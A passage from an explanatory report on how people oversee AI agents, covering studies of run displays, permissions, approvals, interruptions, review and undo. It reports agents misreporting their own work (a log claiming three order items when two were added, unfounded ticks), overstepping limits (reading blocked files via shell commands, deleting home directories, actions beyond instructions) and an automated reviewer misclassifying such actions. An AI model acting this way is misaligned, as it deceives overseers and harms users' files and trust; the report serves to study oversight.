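In the first study, participants used this standard display and found it long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find. Only three of the participants noticed. In another task, the participant believed the written log, which listed three items added to a restaurant order, although the browser showed two.

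The second study compared three shorter displays of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A "citation" display gave a short explanation of the answer with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, for example that the family didn't live in the state.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
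|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart showed the process most directly but was the worst at revealing errors. Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A reasonable process can still include a misread price, which a summary of the steps hides. However, each display was tested on a different set of three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants took the longest with the specification and returned to the full record more often to work out what the agent had done.

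For the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full record, with links to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one.

| | Standard display | Combined display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
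| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The combined display made almost no difference to accuracy. It may have helped people find errors faster, but with so few participants the gain could be chance. There is slightly better evidence that confidence rose among people who accepted wrong answers, which is worrying. One possible reason is the green tick beside each requirement that the agent had supposedly met. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display still showed a tick.

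A better-organized record of an agent's work helps people who already know what they are looking for. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 participants answered questions about what a coding agent had done, where it had gone wrong and why. They were faster and more accurate with a structured display called VibeTrace than with the agent's ordinary terminal output. But the questions directed their attention to particular parts of the run, whereas a user outside a study has to decide whether to look for an error at all.

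Showing users more steps therefore doesn't always improve oversight. A user needs detail to find a wrong click, but more detail takes longer to read, and a tidy account of the steps can make a wrong result more convincing. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) recommends an overview that lets users open individual steps when they need to. Mittal and colleagues suggest organizing the record around what the user asked for and including evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own report, such as screenshots. For the shopper, a screenshot of the order with the size highlighted would probably be more useful than a list of every click.

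## When can a user step in, and does it help?

A chatbot's user can correct a wrong answer by sending another message. An agent's user may have seven chances to step in, from setting permissions before the run to undoing its effects afterwards. The table compares these chances with a chat message, using the size 42 shoe return as the example.

| Chance to step in | What the user must know | How long it lasts | What it costs |
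|---|---|---|---|
| Another message to a chatbot | That the answer is wrong or incomplete | Until the user acts on the answer | A few seconds |
| Setting permissions | Which actions could do harm, such as paying for something | Until the agent takes such an action | Writing rules, and losing useful work that they block |
| Agreeing on a plan | What a good plan would contain | Until the agent starts | Reading and correcting the plan |
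| Answering a question | The answer, such as which pair fits | As long as the agent waits | An interruption |
| Approving an action | What the action will do | Until the user clicks | An interruption for every request |
| Pausing or taking over | That something is going wrong now | Until the next harmful action, perhaps seconds | Watching the run, and doing some of the work |
| Reviewing the result | What the right result looks like | Until someone relies on the result | Minutes or hours of checking |
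| Undoing | What the agent changed, and where | Until the saved copy expires or someone else acts on the change | Anything from one command to a permanent loss |

### Permissions and plans

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise software agents. The developers described four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works, and reviewing the result. The interviews took place in mid-2025, most of the tasks were small, and 12 of the developers worked at the researchers' own company. The study is therefore better evidence of what experienced users do than of how common each practice is.

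Limits a user sets in advance cover only the harms the user has thought of. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while others left the default settings unchanged. A chatbot's user doesn't have to predict mistakes, because they can see a mistake and then write a correction.

A rule can also fail to stop the action it targets. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files or had flaws that would let them do so. In 77 of the reports, restrictions on the agent's built-in tools didn't cover the command line. For example, an agent that couldn't open a file with its file-reading tool could print the contents with a shell command.

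Users also write rules that are too broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The policies that participants wrote blocked less unwanted behaviour than approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

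Agreeing on a plan is more like a conversation, because the agent has changed nothing yet and the user can object in ordinary language. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to take individual actions. This suggests people read plans more carefully, although plans may also contain more to object to.

The developers in the interviews found that agreeing on a design first took less work than changing the code later. They also split large tasks into small parts that were easier to check. Their main difficulty was judging how much detail the agent needed. An agent can still make mistakes when carrying out a good plan, such as ticking the size 41 shoes when the plan is to select size 42.

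### Questions from the agent

Answering a question from the agent takes the user about as much effort as answering a chat message. But this relies on the agent to notice the problem, and XLANG Lab found that agents on OSWorld 2.0 often guessed when they should have asked.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents ask questions when their instructions are incomplete. It tested every combination of five models and four harnesses on 48 tasks. Each task had one version with full instructions and six in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or a constraint (such as not opening confidential files) was ambiguous or missing. Each combination ran every version three times, for 20,160 runs in total.

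The agents asked for clarification in about 14% of the runs with incomplete instructions. Agents in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of these runs, while the averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5% and 10.7%.

Nobody answered the questions, so the researchers estimated what answers would have achieved. For each run, they calculated

estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate of the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions. If F is 0.8, a failed run in which the agent asked counts as 0.8 instead of 0. A run in which it didn't ask keeps its original result.

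| Problem with the instructions | Observed success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | Not applicable |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Answers from users would have helped most when the goal was missing, probably because a missing goal is hard to overlook. A missing constraint is much harder to notice. Agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks that lacked a constraint, but every finished run broke the omitted rule. The small estimated gain from answers in these tasks implies that agents asked in only about one run in twenty. Failing an agent for breaking a rule it never received is harsh, but the user bears the consequences either way. Huang and colleagues therefore advise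 users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use.

The estimates are optimistic about how much each question helps, because they assume that the user answers completely and that the agent then works as if it had known everything from the start. Real users may not have the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, requires a good question to concern something that affects the result and that the user is likely to know.

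Training can make agents ask for clarification more often. In a different test, an agent trained with a method called *CLEAT* (2026) did so for 85.6% of vague instructions. It correctly decided whether to ask in about 84% of cases, including those with clear instructions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, in everyday use, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. These figures don't show whether the questions were useful.

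### Approving actions

An approval request comes just before the action, so a refusal can prevent the harm. But the user has to judge the action from what the request shows. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most products show only the raw command on a single line, and some ask "Allow this action?" with no context.

Users may not be able to tell what a command will do even when they see all of it. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent makes a routine request to build a program. The command doesn't show that one of the program's downloaded components contains a malicious script, which reads the user's private access key during the build. Similarly, the shopper wouldn't learn from a request to click "Submit" that the agent ticked the wrong box three steps earlier, unless the request listed the size and refund method.

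Many people don't read permission requests. In a small study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read them carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

An experiment by the company gives stronger evidence. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them it was about approvals. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

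The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, where none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was comparing the testers with auto mode, its own alternative to manual approval. In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. This second model blocked 89% of the commands that the testers saw.

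A chatbot's user writes a correction only when there is something to correct, but an agent's approval requests appear whether or not anything is wrong, so most of the user's effort goes into reviewing harmless actions. Rejecting an action may also achieve less than the user expects, because the agent can try to reach the same result another way. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, recommend that products let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

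### Pausing and taking over

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied when people step in during a run. They recorded 20 people using a web agent, which the participants could pause or override at any step. Each person did ten set tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and ten of their own choice, for a total of 400 runs.

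On the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person took 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the agent averaged 6.1 steps and the person 0.9. The paper also reports a total of 1,476 human steps, about three times what these averages imply, so it is unclear how much people intervened.

People stepped in for three main reasons. They corrected errors, such as the agent choosing a location filter before it had finished the product search. They added preferences that they had left out or that the agent had ignored. People often didn't realize a preference mattered until they saw the agent go against it, for example by choosing the wrong brand of toothpaste. They also took over when a website was too difficult for the agent, or when they feared a mistake they couldn't reverse.

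The researchers then sorted the participants into four groups by how often and how late in the run they stepped in, how much they did, and whether they gave control back.

| Group | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Takeover | Steps in rarely and late, then usually finishes the task alone |
| Hands-on | Steps in often and does a lot, sometimes returning control |
| Hands-off | Lets the agent work from start to finish |
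| Collaborative | Steps in early for specific corrections, then returns control |

The four groups are a useful description, but they may not be distinct types of user. The study had only 20 participants, and the method divides people into however many groups the researchers request.

If an agent could predict when its user would want to step in, it could pause at those moments and otherwise carry on. Guo and colleagues trained models to make this prediction and tested them on 251 steps, about 37 of which were interventions. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, the same as if it had never predicted an intervention. It did find some interventions, but its F1 score for them, which combines how many it found with how often the interventions it predicted were real, was only 0.30 out of 1. Predicting an intervention at every step would have scored 0.26.

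The 61–63% improvement the paper reports is in percentage points, measured against untrained versions of the same models, which were right on 18–24% of steps. The researchers also put their models into a working web agent, which 16 people rated 36.8% higher on average than participants had rated the earlier agent. But 12 of the 16 had never used the earlier agent, and the ratings don't show whether more tasks succeeded.

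Experienced users seem to rely more on interruption than on approval. In Anthropic's usage data, new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while very experienced users did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions). Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching for problems, though experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks.

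The developers in the interviews rarely watched their agents work. When they did notice a problem, telling the agent about it didn't always help, and one developer had to stop the agent and restart it with a better prompt. In Hu and colleagues' desktop tests, however, strong models recovered about twice as often when given the location of the error. Stepping in can help, but correcting an agent halfway through a task is less reliable than correcting a chatbot, because the agent's earlier actions may already have caused damage.

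### Reviewing the result

Review was the form of oversight that the developers discussed most. One read every line of code for important projects, but many took shortcuts:

- They treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had worked as planned.
- They treated passed tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the changes, or the agent's summary of them, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

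Dhanorkar and colleagues consider such shortcuts necessary because nobody can check everything a fast agent produces. But the first is risky because coding agents often abandon planned steps, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, and the second is risky because code can pass tests and still have defects. Some developers addressed the second risk by reviewing the tests, which is often easier than reviewing all the code.

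Corrections at this stage also take more work than they do in conversation. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user asks again and reads one new reply. But an agent may change several other files while fixing its code, so the developers felt they had to review everything again after each correction.

### What undo can reverse

A user can remove a chatbot's error by deleting the wrong reply, provided that nobody has acted on it, but deleting an agent's messages doesn't undo its actions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that if the agent has a lasting memory, the software must also remove the abandoned steps from it, or the agent may read them again later.

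Some products let users restore files. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves a checkpoint each time the user sends a message. The user can return the code, the conversation or both to that point. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, normally for about 30 days.

| Change | Does returning to a checkpoint reverse it? |
|---|---|
| An edit with the agent's own file-editing tools | Yes, while the saved copy exists |
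| A file that a shell command changed or deleted | No |
| An edit by a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts | Usually not |
| An edit by the user or by another session | Usually not |

The gap in the second row is serious because agents often delete files with shell commands. These checkpoints would not have restored either of the home directories that agents deleted in August 2026. Checkpoints in the coding tool Kiro last only for the current session and don't cover files outside the working folder. Anthropic advises users to keep using version control alongside checkpoints, since it stores a project's history separately.

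Zhong and colleagues looked at what happened after agents damaged or exposed files. Where the outcome was known, 31% of cases were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort, and 40% involved a permanent loss. Some of the permanent harm came from leaks, which no backup can reverse. People are probably more likely to report serious losses, so permanent loss may make up a smaller share of cases in everyday use.

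Effects outside the user's computer, such as payments, are even harder to undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to undo anything, and methods for reversing outside effects were the rarest.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause a new error. If the harness returns the shoe agent to a point before it submitted the form, the agent has no record of the submission and may submit it again. Wang and colleagues describe systems that prevent this by keeping a separate record of actions that have already reached the outside world. Other systems try to cancel such actions, but cancellation depends on the shop's cooperation and can fail. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, restoring the agents' own state would not have been enough.

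### Frequent approval or long unattended runs?

The best argument for frequent approval is that some actions can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If every action had this chance independently, the chance of at least one irreversible action in a run of 100 would be

1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55

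In practice, such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many runs contain none. But a long run can still be unsafe even when the rate per action is low.

A person may also have information that an automated reviewer lacks, such as which shoes fit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an early version of its reviewer allowed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond an agent's instructions. In those cases, the reviewer usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review of critical systems.

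The case for long unattended runs is that people rarely keep reviewing carefully. They approve nearly everything, and the testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the requests added up. Stopping for each request also removes much of the benefit of having an agent. By contrast, the early automated reviewer mistakenly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, or about two in a run of 500, and the agent can usually find another way to continue.

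Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026.

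*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found that commercial agents often offer only frequent permission requests or an automated reviewer that the user has little control over.

It is hard to justify an agent asking about every action in routine work that the user can easily reverse, such as editing files under version control. Asking for approval is more useful before payments, submissions, publication and permanent deletion, especially if the request shows the details that matter. People also seem to prefer some checks during the work. In another experiment cited by Salerno and colleagues, 48 participants preferred confirming progress at selected points to confirming everything at the end.

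Zhong and colleagues built a system that holds all of an agent's file changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with the ordinary system and interrupted the user less. The system can't take back a payment or an email once the agent has sent it, so those actions still need a check beforehand.
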